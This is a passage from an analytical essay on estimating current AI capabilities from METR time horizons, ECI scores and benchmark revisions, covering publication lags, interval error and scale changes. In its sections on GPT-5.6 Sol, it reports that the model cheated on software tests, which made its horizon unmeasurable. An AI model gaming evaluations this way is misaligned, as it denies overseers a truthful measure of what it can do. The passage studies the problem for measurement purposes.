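With more rows, the incomplete cells would form a triangle in the bottom right-hand corner. Their values can be estimated from the completed rows. Five of the seven results for 2025, or 71%, came within 30 days. If the same share applied to early 2026, the two results already in would imply a total of 2 ÷ 0.71 = 2.8, with roughly one still to come. Two more arrived, which is about as close as can be expected of an estimate based on seven models.

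The statistical name for the problem is right truncation: a result enters the data only if its lag is shorter than the time since release. For a model released on day r, in data collected on day T, the chance of seeing a lag of d days is:

P(lag = d, given a published result) = f(d) / F(T − r)

f(d) is the share of all lags that are exactly d days, and F(T − r) is the share no longer than the time since the model's release. Dividing by F(T − r) accounts for the fact that a model released 20 days ago can only contribute a lag of 20 days or less. METR had published nine of the results in the lag table by 2 April, seven of them (78%) within 30 days of the model's release. Choosing f to make the nine lags as probable as possible under this formula lowers that share to 75%. The correction is small because only two of the nine models were recent.

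Both methods use only models with published results, so they estimate how long a result takes if it comes at all. Epidemiologists have little choice, because they don't know about a case until someone reports it. Public AI models are different, since everybody knows the release dates of those still waiting. GPT-5.5 is a censored observation with a lag of more than 112 days, and a survival curve can include it. The usual estimator, named after Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier, gives the share of models still without a result after t days:

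S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all lags tᵢ up to t

In this formula, dᵢ is the number of models whose result came after exactly tᵢ days, and nᵢ is the number that had waited that long. For the 15 models in the lag table, the share still waiting falls to 73% after one day, 60% after 15 days, 47% after 36 and 33% after 55. Claude Fable 5 leaves the calculation at 65 days because it could not be observed for longer. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the four models left, received its result at 77 days, which lowers the share to 25%.

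The median lag is therefore 36 days, against 15 for completed lags alone. The curve has no mean, because it never reaches zero.

### Models that may never get a result

The survival curve assumes that censored models will go on to receive results at the same rate as other models that waited as long. That is reasonable if every model is eventually evaluated, but METR does not promise this. It prioritizes evaluations that inform assessments of risk from autonomous AI, and it sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. Some models in the table may have no lag to measure, because METR never intended to test them.

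This objection does not change the median. Eight of the 15 models had results within 36 days, so the median stays at 36 whether the four unmeasured models got theirs the next day or never. The median does depend on which models are in the table. Adding eight more untested releases would leave fewer than half of the models with a result, and there would be no median. The share of models still without a result after several months is much less certain, since it depends on only four models and on METR's reasons for leaving them out.

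The gaps would do little harm to an estimate of the frontier if METR skipped only weak models. METR has skipped weak models before. When METR (2026) moved to its new suite in January, it re-estimated horizons for 14 of the 33 models that already had them. It left out some because they had been far from the frontier when they were released, and others because they were no longer available or would have needed large changes to the harness.

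In 2026, though, the missing models include some of the strongest. METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it "can stand behind", and such estimates are harder to get for strong models. GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case. METR had access to it before release and published its summary on 26 June. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimates of the time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. METR considers no figure in that range, which spans more than four and a half doublings, reliable, but it did judge that the model was not far above the state of the art.

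GPT-5.6 Sol does not fit easily into a survival curve because its evaluation finished without producing a measurement. It would be misleading to count the model as still waiting for a figure or as having one. Statisticians treat such an outcome as a competing event, one that ends the wait without producing the expected result. They then estimate separately the chances of a usable figure, a failed measurement and a decision not to test. METR's record is too short to estimate all three.

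Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more, so the abilities of a model that can complete tasks of that length are hard to measure even if it does not cheat. A nowcaster should therefore not treat a missing result as neutral. For a minor model, it probably reflects METR's priorities, but for a flagship it is weak evidence that the model is at or beyond the range METR can measure. The evidence is weak because METR's small staff could also explain the missing result.

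### Converting days into missed capability

On a steady trend, a delay converts directly into capability:

missed doublings = days ÷ doubling time in days

missed ECI points = days × points per year ÷ 365

The table uses two of METR's doubling times, 131 and 89 days, and two rates for the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's rate is 14 points a year. The other rate, 16.4 points a year since August 2025, is for OpenAI's internal version of the index and comes from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

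| Days | Horizon growth, 131-day doubling | Horizon growth, 89-day doubling | ECI points at 14 a year | ECI points at 16.4 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | × 1.08 | × 1.12 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 36 | × 1.21 | × 1.32 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 77 | × 1.50 | × 1.82 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 161 | × 2.34 | × 3.50 | 6.2 | 7.2 |

The ECI and time-horizon scales agree fairly well, though they are not independent. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 ECI points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days.

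A lag of 36 days is a small problem by these figures. It corresponds to 1.4 ECI points, while Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 extends more than three points either side of the estimate. But the median lag understates how old the evidence usually is, because the newest result keeps ageing until another is published. On 19 February 2026, the newest model with a METR result was GPT-5.2, released 70 days earlier. The next day it was Claude Opus 4.6, released 15 days earlier. Opus 4.6 was 63 days old by 9 April, and was then replaced by GPT-5.4, which was 36 days old. By 13 August, no newer public model had received a figure, and GPT-5.4 was 161 days old (last row of the table).

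Anyone estimating current capabilities should use the time from the newest measured model's release to the day of the estimate as the lag. On 13 August, treating the newest public figure as current would have understated the trend by a factor of 2.3 to 3.5.

### How far academic papers trail the frontier

Most published evaluations of AI come from academics in fields such as medicine and law, who are much further behind than METR. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched the OpenAlex database for papers dated between January 2022 and 1 April 2026. Their keywords returned 112,303 records, of which 18,574 evaluated large language models. For 12,668 papers, they could compare the tested model's ECI score with that of the best model then publicly available. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

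The median paper tested a model 10.45 ECI points below the best one available when the test took place, and the gap widened by 4.07 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. At 14 points a year, 10.45 points is about nine months of progress.

The main weakness of this estimate is that Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates, because only 18.4% of the papers with full text gave them. If they dated a test too late, they compared the model with a frontier that didn't exist at the time of the test, which enlarged the gap. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or three months, though those papers may have had more careful authors who also chose better models. The true median could be well below 10 points, but in both samples the typical paper tested a model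 behind the frontier.

The age of the tested models explains only part of the gap between published evaluations and the frontier. Some researchers tested a cheaper member of a model family, such as GPT-4o-mini, when the stronger GPT-4o was already available. Gringras and Salahshoor call this tier lag and distinguish it from temporal lag, the difference in release dates. Faster publication would not reduce tier lag or make papers report their settings. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of full texts disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

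The gap also excludes progress made after the test. If a paper comes out a year after its test, the reader is another 14 points behind at Epoch's rate. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested, which makes it easy to mistake old results for evidence about current models. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun the experiments, so their audit cannot show how many conclusions a better model would overturn. If such a paper gives the date of the test, a nowcaster can still use it as evidence about the named model on that date.

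### Delay caused by dropping hard tasks

An evaluator can publish on time and still report a dangerous capability late if its test is too easy. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated how this might happen when money is short. The simulated AI's time horizon doubles every seven months from 2025 to 2030, and an evaluator tests it every three months. A full test covers the range from tasks the AI completes 90% of the time to tasks it completes 10% of the time. A task twice as long costs twice as much, and an evaluator on a reduced budget drops the hardest tasks first.

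Bova compared two ways for an evaluator to detect when the time horizon passes 2²⁰ seconds, or 291 hours of human work. One fits a logistic curve to the results, as METR does. The other adds up success rates at each level of difficulty, giving harder levels more weight, and reports a crossing when the total reaches 62.5. The logistic method detected the crossing at about the right time even after large budget cuts. The weighted score needed close to a full budget to do the same. With smaller budgets it detected the crossing late or missed it entirely, and it missed it more often as the budget shrank.

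A worked example shows why. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. A full test then runs from one ninth of the AI's time horizon h to nine times h. If the evaluator has a fraction φ of the full budget, its longest affordable task is:

longest task = h × (1/9 + φ × (9 − 1/9))

Half the budget pays for tasks up to 4.6 times the horizon, because the few longest tasks cost so much. The AI rarely solves tasks longer than that, but they carry the most weight, and dropping them lowers its weighted total by about 5%. It needs one more doubling to make up the difference, which takes seven months on Bova's trend. A tenth of the budget pays only for tasks no longer than the horizon. The total then falls by about 30%, and the AI needs nearly eight more doublings. The logistic curve is unaffected because it treats a dropped task as missing,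 while the weighted total in effect counts it as failed.

Bova argues against lowering the pass mark when the evaluator shortens the test, because people who set such thresholds have a certain severity of task in mind, and an easier test represents a lower level of threat.

The assumed trend affects the length of the delay much more than the comparison between the methods. A delay of one extra doubling lasts seven months in the simulation, but would last 131 or 89 days at METR's more recent rates. In each case, the AI is equally far past the threshold when the evaluator notices. The trend matters more for Bova's finding that some crossings go undetected. Kwa and colleagues measured a time horizon of about an hour for the best model of early 2025. Reaching 291 hours from there takes about eight doublings, which at seven months each would last until late 2029. The simulated evaluators then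 have at most about a year to detect the crossing before the simulation ends. Some of those counted as never detecting it might have done so if the simulation had continued into 2031.

Bova's measure of delay is the median extra time among runs in which detection happened, so it leaves out the worst failures, where detection never happened. An average of METR's completed lags has the same flaw.

The fixed slope is a more serious limitation because it favours the logistic method. Bova found that the slopes of real models' curves varied considerably, but gave every simulated AI the average slope. The evaluator then fits a logistic curve to data generated from a logistic curve, so results on easy tasks can be extrapolated accurately to hard ones. This may not be true of real models. Suppose the longest remaining tasks take four hours and a model solves 80% of them. If the odds of success halve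 with each doubling of length, its 50% horizon is 16 hours. If the slope beyond four hours is 1.5 times as steep, the horizon is about 10 hours, and if it is two thirds as steep, the horizon is 32 hours. An evaluator can't distinguish these cases using results on shorter tasks if the slope changes only beyond four hours.

The nearly flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is a change of this kind. The steady rise on longer tasks supports Bova's assumption over the range that METR can test, but a threshold of 291 hours is far beyond that range. METR already uses the logistic method, yet its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned 3.7 doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, that interval amounts to more than two years of uncertainty about when a similar model would cross a threshold.

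## Errors and revisions in published capability figures

Estimates of current capabilities would contain measurement error even if evaluators tested every model on release day. By the day of GPT-5's release in August 2025, METR had estimated its 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. In January 2026 METR revised this to 3 hours 34 minutes, mainly because it had changed its tasks. A forecaster who used the first estimate would have started more than a third below the revised one, despite having up-to-date evidence.

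METR publishes a confidence interval with each time-horizon estimate, but the interval covers only part of the error. The rest comes from choices that METR holds fixed when calculating the interval, such as how to score a doubtful run. These errors become visible only when someone makes a different choice or revises the figure.

### How METR calculates its intervals

METR gives each horizon a 95% interval, using a method called bootstrapping, which imitates repeated tests by drawing at random from the results of one test. The steps are:

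1. Draw families of related tasks at random from the suite, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original. Some families will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Draw tasks within each family in the same way, and then runs within each task.
3. Fit the logistic curve to this artificial set of results and note where it crosses 50%.
4. Repeat many times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the horizons.

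Sampling whole task families keeps METR from overcounting its evidence. A model that solves one task in a family will probably solve the others, so ten related tasks provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

The interval therefore describes how much the horizon might change if METR replaced the whole suite with fresh tasks of the same kind. METR points out that this overstates the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. The order of two models can also be more certain than it appears from their overlapping intervals, because a suite that happens to contain long tasks that suit AI raises both models' figures. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its figure for GPT-5.2, the previous leader. Lee concluded that the newer model was better, but that it was hard to say by how much, and that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

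### Why the upper end widens

The intervals have become wider and more lopsided as models have improved. The first three rows below use METR's figures of January 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon, hours | 95% interval, hours | Estimate ÷ lower end | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8–12.2 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
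| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 5.3–66 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 | 8.5–55 | 1.9 | 3.4 |

The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by METR researcher Cotra (2026). It accompanies a corrected estimate, which replaced METR's initial figure of about 14.5 hours.

A curve needs failures to fix its 50% point. Suppose a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks, and the evaluator also measures its success on eight-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two points gives these horizons:

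| Success on 8-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 40% | 5.8 hours |
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 60% | 13 hours |
| 70% | 30 hours |
| 80% | 280 hours |

A higher success rate on the long tasks raises and flattens the curve, and both changes push the crossing point further out. From a success rate of 60%, a ten-point error downwards reduces the estimate by five hours, while a ten-point error upwards adds 17 hours and a further ten points add another 250 hours.

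Errors of ten points are quite likely with so few long tasks. METR's data included 19 software engineering tasks that would take a human more than eight hours, and Cotra counted 14 that Opus 4.6 solved at least some of the time, including four it solved reliably. If the 19 tasks were unrelated and the true success rate were 60%, the standard error would be about 11 points. That error alone covers roughly the range from 8 to 30 hours in the example.

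Adding long tasks helps narrow the interval around an estimate. In January, METR expanded its suite from 14 to 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The gap between the estimate and the upper end was wider again for Opus 4.6, which came out a week later.

Mythos Preview reached the ceiling of METR's test suite, which has only five tasks of 16 hours or more. Even if a model solved all five, and the five were unrelated, one could be 95% sure only that its success rate on such tasks was above 55%. The result would support a horizon of at least 16 hours but would not show how much longer it might be. Bootstrapping can't fill this gap, because a model that never fails a task will not fail it in any resample.

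The upper end of 55 hours for Mythos Preview deserves little trust. It is lower than the 66 hours for Opus 4.6, a weaker model, even though METR had no better way of finding the stronger model's limits. Beyond the length of the longest tasks, the upper end depends on the shape of the fitted curve. For nowcasting, the result is better treated as a lower bound, which is consistent with METR's own wording.

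### How to count a run in which the model cheated

A model's capabilities can also be hard to measure if it cheats on the test. METR (2026) calculated three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of counting the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
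| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none stated |

Every row uses the same model, tasks and runs. A reader who saw only the first row would conclude that the horizon was very probably below 40 hours, but the other two estimates are above that.

The interval can't include this disagreement, because METR applies a single rule before it resamples. Every artificial set of results then contains the same decision. To include the choice of rule, an analyst has to add a second term:

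total variance = average variance within each rule + variance between the rules' estimates

If the analyst gives the standard rule a weight of 80% and the other two 10% each, the variation between the rules has a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings, even with the last estimate set at only 270 hours. The interval of 5 to 40 hours implies a standard deviation of just under 0.8 doublings. The choice of rule is therefore still the larger source of error, even with a strong preference for the standard rule.

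Counting a cheated run as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving such runs out removes the only data on several long tasks, which matter most to the estimate. The standard rule keeps the comparison with earlier models fair, but it probably understates ability, because a model that cheats on a task may have been able to solve it honestly. METR also believes that the prompts in the harness and the wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats. The horizon under the standard rule could then change with the wording even if the model's ability stayed the same.

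METR had no reliable time horizon for the model, so it used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far above the state of the art. This was a sensible use of the available evidence, but a forecaster who treats the judgement as new confirmation of the trend would count the trend twice.

### Harnesses, human times and the shape of the curve

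Elicitation creates a similar problem, because the interval describes only the model's performance in the harness METR chose. In January METR moved from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. It ran five models in both on the same set of old tasks.

| Model | Vivaria, minutes | Inspect, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
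| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

The typical difference (the root mean square) is 0.36 doublings, or a factor of about 1.3. Some of it is random variation between runs. METR found a statistically significant difference in average scores only for GPT-4o and o3, which both did better in Vivaria. On the new suite, o3 scored 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect, so it no longer did worse in Inspect.

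The variances of independent errors add, so the harness error matters little when the interval is already wide. Including a harness error of 0.36 doublings raises the standard deviation for Opus 4.6 only from 0.95 to 1.02, the value of s_L in the earlier illustrative calculation. For GPT-5, whose interval implies a standard deviation of 0.52, including the same error raises it to 0.63.

The comparison probably underestimates total elicitation error. METR's staff set up both systems, and both were general-purpose. A developer who builds a harness for one model, or allows it far more computing time, might get much better results. Weak elicitation can only make an estimate too low, so averaging over more tasks will not remove the error.

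The human times on the horizontal axis have errors too. METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26. Its January revision changed the human times for 26 tasks across the whole suite. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people from its own circle, and concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing of substance.

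The effect of such an error depends on which tasks it affects. If everyone METR timed were 30% slower than a typical professional, every horizon would be 30% too long, but the order of the models and the growth rate would still be right. An error limited to long tasks is worse for a nowcast. If the estimated times for all tasks above eight hours were double the true ones, the newest models' horizons could appear up to twice as long as they are, while older models' horizons would be correct, so the growth rate would also be too high. Bootstrapping doesn't account for either error, because it resamples tasks without changing their human times. Witkin's objection is therefore a strong argument against reading the hours literally, but it is not a reason to ignore the ranking.

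Every resample also assumes a logistic curve. Fithian refitted the horizons without METR's straight-line assumption, and the new horizons better predicted results held back from the fit. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with every horizon, especially when a benchmark adds longer tasks.

### METR's longer tasks of November 2026

METR switched to a new task suite, TH2, in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says TH2 includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports the main result, which is that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that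 this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A working week is about 40 hours, two and a half times the old limit of 16. The 40-hour figure comes from the new tasks and the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 from the old ones, so their ratio reflects the change of test as well as nine months of progress in models. Separating the two effects requires results from models that METR has run on both suites.

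Longer tasks allow a test to measure higher levels of capability, but human completion times for them are harder to obtain. Timing three people on each of 20 week-long tasks would take 2,400 hours of skilled work, not counting attempts by people who gave up. Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix on difficulty estimation and human baselines, another on time-horizon diagnostics, and a section of robustness checks. If estimated times again outnumber measured ones, the new suite will have reduced some of the error from having too few long tasks but added error in how long those tasks take people.

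Developers have used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, to make large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. METR therefore included open-ended AI research tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

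A test that every model fails shows that the models are below some level but not how far below, so it can't show whether one model is closer to success than another. The philosophy task is more useful for tracking progress because the models earned scores that METR could compare with human ones. Both tasks also depend on human graders, who can disagree or share a bias that more runs would not remove.

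Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America on the update, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested six models on its own staff's tasks and none met its standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). A single horizon of a week would hide this gap. An estimate of present capability should report results for checkable tasks separately from any results for judgement, because the error in one is weak evidence of the error in the other.

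### What revisions have done to published figures

When an evaluator revises a figure, the size of the change is a rough measure of the errors that the figure's uncertainty interval left out. The largest set of revisions dates from January 2026, when METR changed its task suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, and published old and new time horizons for seven models. The table also includes revisions from other causes and other benchmarks.

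| Figure | Earlier | Later | Change | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version), horizon | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% | New suite |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version), horizon | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% | New suite |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, horizon | 56 min | 60 min | +7% | New suite |
| Claude Opus 4, horizon | 86 min | 101 min | +18% | New suite |
| o3, horizon | 94 min | 121 min | +29% | New suite |
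| GPT-5, horizon | 138 min | 214 min | +55% | New suite |
| Claude Opus 4.5, horizon | 289 min | 320 min | +11% | New suite |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, horizon | 162 min | 173 min | +7% | New estimate on the old suite |
| Claude Opus 4.6, horizon | 14.5 hours | 12 hours | −17% | Corrected curve fit |
| o1, ECI | 142.3 | 142.7 | +0.4 points | Refitted index |
| ARC-AGI-3, best score at launch | 0.37% | 0.50% | +0.13 points | Revised paper |
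| FrontierMath Tier 4, number of problems | 50 | 43 | −7 | Errors in problems |

In its evaluation report, METR estimated 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes. By January the estimate on the old suite was 173 minutes, with an interval of 81 to 411. A figure can therefore change by several per cent within a few months even without a new suite.

METR corrected the Opus 4.6 figure because of a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The fix, made on 3 March 2026, lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Such a penalty can flatten the curve, which raises the horizon most for models that solve nearly every task, for the reason shown in the earlier example. The January figures in the table predate the fix. By April, Lee was giving about three hours for GPT-5, so within eight months the model had published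 horizons of roughly 2.3, 3.6 and 3 hours. Anyone who quotes a horizon should give its date and the version of the suite.

Epoch AI fits all ECI scores together, so new results for one model can change the scores of others. The revision to o1's score is far smaller than the uncertainty interval for Claude Fable 5, which extends about three points either way.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, all of which people can solve. The revision raised the top score by only a few percentage points, but that was an increase of about a third. It also changed the leader from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to Claude Opus 4.6, which would have mattered more than the new score to a forecaster tracking which company was ahead.

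In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. The earlier version had errors in 42% of its problems. Such errors lower scores more as models improve. If a fifth of a test's answers are wrong, a model that can solve 10% of the problems loses about two points and scores 8%, while one that can solve all of them loses 20 points and scores 80%. The remaining fifth would then appear to be problems that no model could solve.

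### Comparing the revisions with the stated intervals

METR says its new estimates generally fall within the old intervals, and those for six of the seven models do. The exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes is just below the old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

The intervals describe how much the estimates would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but METR kept 155 of the old 170, so revisions should be smaller than the intervals imply. If every task carried equal weight and the new tasks were of the same kind as the old ones, the standard deviation of a revision would be about 0.6 times that of the original estimate. For the five models released since 2025, this predicts a typical revision of 0.36 doublings, and the actual figure was 0.35.

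For the two versions of GPT-4, the same calculation predicts a fall of about 0.3 doublings, but their estimates fell by 0.6 and 1.2. METR thinks the tasks and random variation caused most of the changes, and that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Its new infrastructure may also have contributed to the changes for older models, since GPT-4o's estimate fell by 35% when METR moved to Inspect and kept the tasks the same.

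The close match for the newer models is weak evidence that the intervals are accurate. All five estimates rose, by 23% on average, because they share the same new tasks, so the five revisions are not much more informative than one. They also can't test the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview, where the old suite had almost no tasks.

Revisions affect the distances between models more than their order. The seven models rank the same on both suites, but Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one, which almost halves the gap when measured in doublings. These revisions fit Lewis's view that benchmark scores rank models better than they measure the gaps between them. Estimates of which model currently leads are therefore more reliable than estimates of how far ahead it is.

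### An audit of the evidence for progress

A revision that raises every horizon by the same factor does little harm to a forecast, because the analyst can rescale the old figures. The growth rate also changes if the revision raises longer horizons by larger factors. Costa looked for revisions of this second kind in the audit of August 2026. The audit began as an attempt to forecast capability milestones, but Costa abandoned the forecast after finding that the public record could not support it without strong extra assumptions.

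The audit describes a published result as

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

where θ is the model's underlying ability, p is the prompting method or harness, r is the computing budget allowed during the test, j is the judge or scoring rule, and ε is random error. The function h belongs to a particular version of a benchmark. A score can thus change because of the model or because of anything else in the formula. Costa's record dates 144 events, among them 62 model releases, 62 benchmark results and 20 others such as corrections, changes of method and discoveries that test questions had leaked into training data.

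Costa fitted a line to the logarithms of the old and new horizons for the seven systems with results on both of METR's suites. A slope of one would mean that each doubling on the old suite matched one doubling on the new one. The slope was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so each doubling on the old suite would match about 1.2 on the new one. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, so no single system accounts for a slope above one.

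The two versions of GPT-4 may together explain the stretch. METR's January table also gives horizons on both the old and new suites for seven models, probably the same seven. A line through them has a slope of 1.26, which falls to 1.03 without the two versions of GPT-4. Among models released since 2025, the new suite appears to have raised horizons by a similar factor, though five models are too few to rule out a moderate stretch. The change of suite would then mainly shift the level of a nowcast that starts from recent models. It matters more for a growth rate estimated from 2023 onward, where METR's doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days.

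The audit's second comparison is between MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope for six systems was 1.31 with scores as plain percentages, 0.98 with the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and 1.98 with the logarithm of the score. The same results can suggest a stretched scale or an unchanged one, depending on the units. Costa notes that the newer test has different questions, answer options and reasoning demands, so even a slope of one would not prove that both tests measure the same ability.

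Missing data were as serious a problem as changing tests. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a METR horizon and an estimate of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. All 35 systems with downloadable weights had compute estimates, but none had a METR horizon in Costa's data. METR's log lists results for several such models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The difference is probably because Costa took horizons from the newer suite, so the finding describes the current version of the measure better than its whole history.

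The record drew on at least 16 sources, but METR supplied so many of the results that the effective number of equally represented sources was only 1.85. Six of the 71 quantitative findings came from peer-reviewed publications.

Costa selected the systems for the forecast that failed, and describes the record as an audit sample, not a complete list. It omits at least four known systems from before the cutoff. The tests of scale are simple regressions that treat the older scores as exact, which can bias the slope. With seven systems, the METR comparison had only a 63% chance of detecting a stretch as large as the one it found, and statistically significant results from low-powered tests tend to exaggerate the effect. The percentages for sources depend on which results Costa collected. The audit provides stronger evidence that analysts cannot assume a constant scale than it does for how far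 METR's scale stretched.

Costa recommends that evaluators plan for revisions by choosing a set of models in advance and running all of them on both the old and new versions of an evaluation. Evaluators need far fewer models to detect a change in scale if the models' scores span the whole range than if they are close together. An evaluator who retests only the current leaders would therefore learn about the change in level but little about the change in scale.

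## Estimating an untested model from its other results

Evaluators can take months to publish a time horizon, but developers usually publish benchmark scores on the day they release a model. Claude Fable 5 still had no METR result 65 days after its release, although its scores on other tests were enough to place it on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). An analyst can estimate a missing horizon by scoring the new model on a common scale with older models, then converting that score into hours using the models that have both a score and a METR result. This estimate relies on evidence about the model itself rather than an assumption about months of unseen progress, but the conversion has errors of its own.

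### The statistical model behind the ECI

The common scale comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They predict an AI model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · (C − D)))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that depends on how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 4, a model scores 88% if its capability is half a unit above the difficulty and 12% if it is half a unit below. The curve flattens at both ends, so a score near 0% or 100% is poor evidence of how far the model's capability is from the benchmark's difficulty.

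Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They chose the parameter values that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They left missing scores out of this calculation rather than filling them in or counting them as failures.

The data do not determine the scale's zero point or unit, because adding one to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does halving them all while doubling the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI sets the same two models to 130 and 150 in the ECI, so one unit equals roughly 24 ECI points.

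Placing a new model means reading the curve backwards. A score p on one benchmark implies a capability of:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

The fitted capability is a compromise among the values implied by all the model's scores. Any error in a benchmark's D carries over directly to the value implied by its score. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated D for the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them and most scores were on the flat part of the curve. This is a problem for nowcasters, who depend on new benchmarks to tell the latest models apart.

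### Converting a score into a time horizon

To convert capability into hours, Ho and colleagues took models with METR results and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their 50% horizons, using about 60% of the models and keeping the rest as a check. The line was:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

It explained 85% of the variation in the log horizons of held-out models (an R² of 0.85). The median for single benchmarks was 62%. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, predicted horizons worse than guessing the average. FrontierMath reached 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a measured horizon.

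By this formula, the 50% horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 ECI points. *The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam) reports a similar rule of thumb of about five ECI points for each doubling of the 80% horizon. Claude Fable 5's ECI score of 162.5 is 12.5 points above GPT-5's, so by that rule its 80% horizon should be about 2.5 doublings longer. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) lists METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5 as 38 minutes, which makes the estimate for Fable 5 about 3.6 hours. Given the interval around Fable 5's ECI score, the estimate ranges from 2.3 to 5.7 hours, not counting any error in converting ECI scores to horizons.

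This method is partly circular because Epoch AI now includes METR's time horizons among the ECI's inputs. The scores of the older models used to fit the line include METR results, while an untested model's score does not, so the older models will lie slightly closer to the line than a new one should. The effect is probably small for models with dozens of other scores.

### How far a new model can fall from the line

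A different handful of models would have given a slightly different line, and individual models would scatter around even a perfect one. A confidence interval covers only the error in the line. A prediction interval covers the scatter as well, and it is the right one for a nowcast of a single model. The two variances are:

confidence variance = s² · (1/n + (x − x̄)² / S)

prediction variance = s² · (1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / S)

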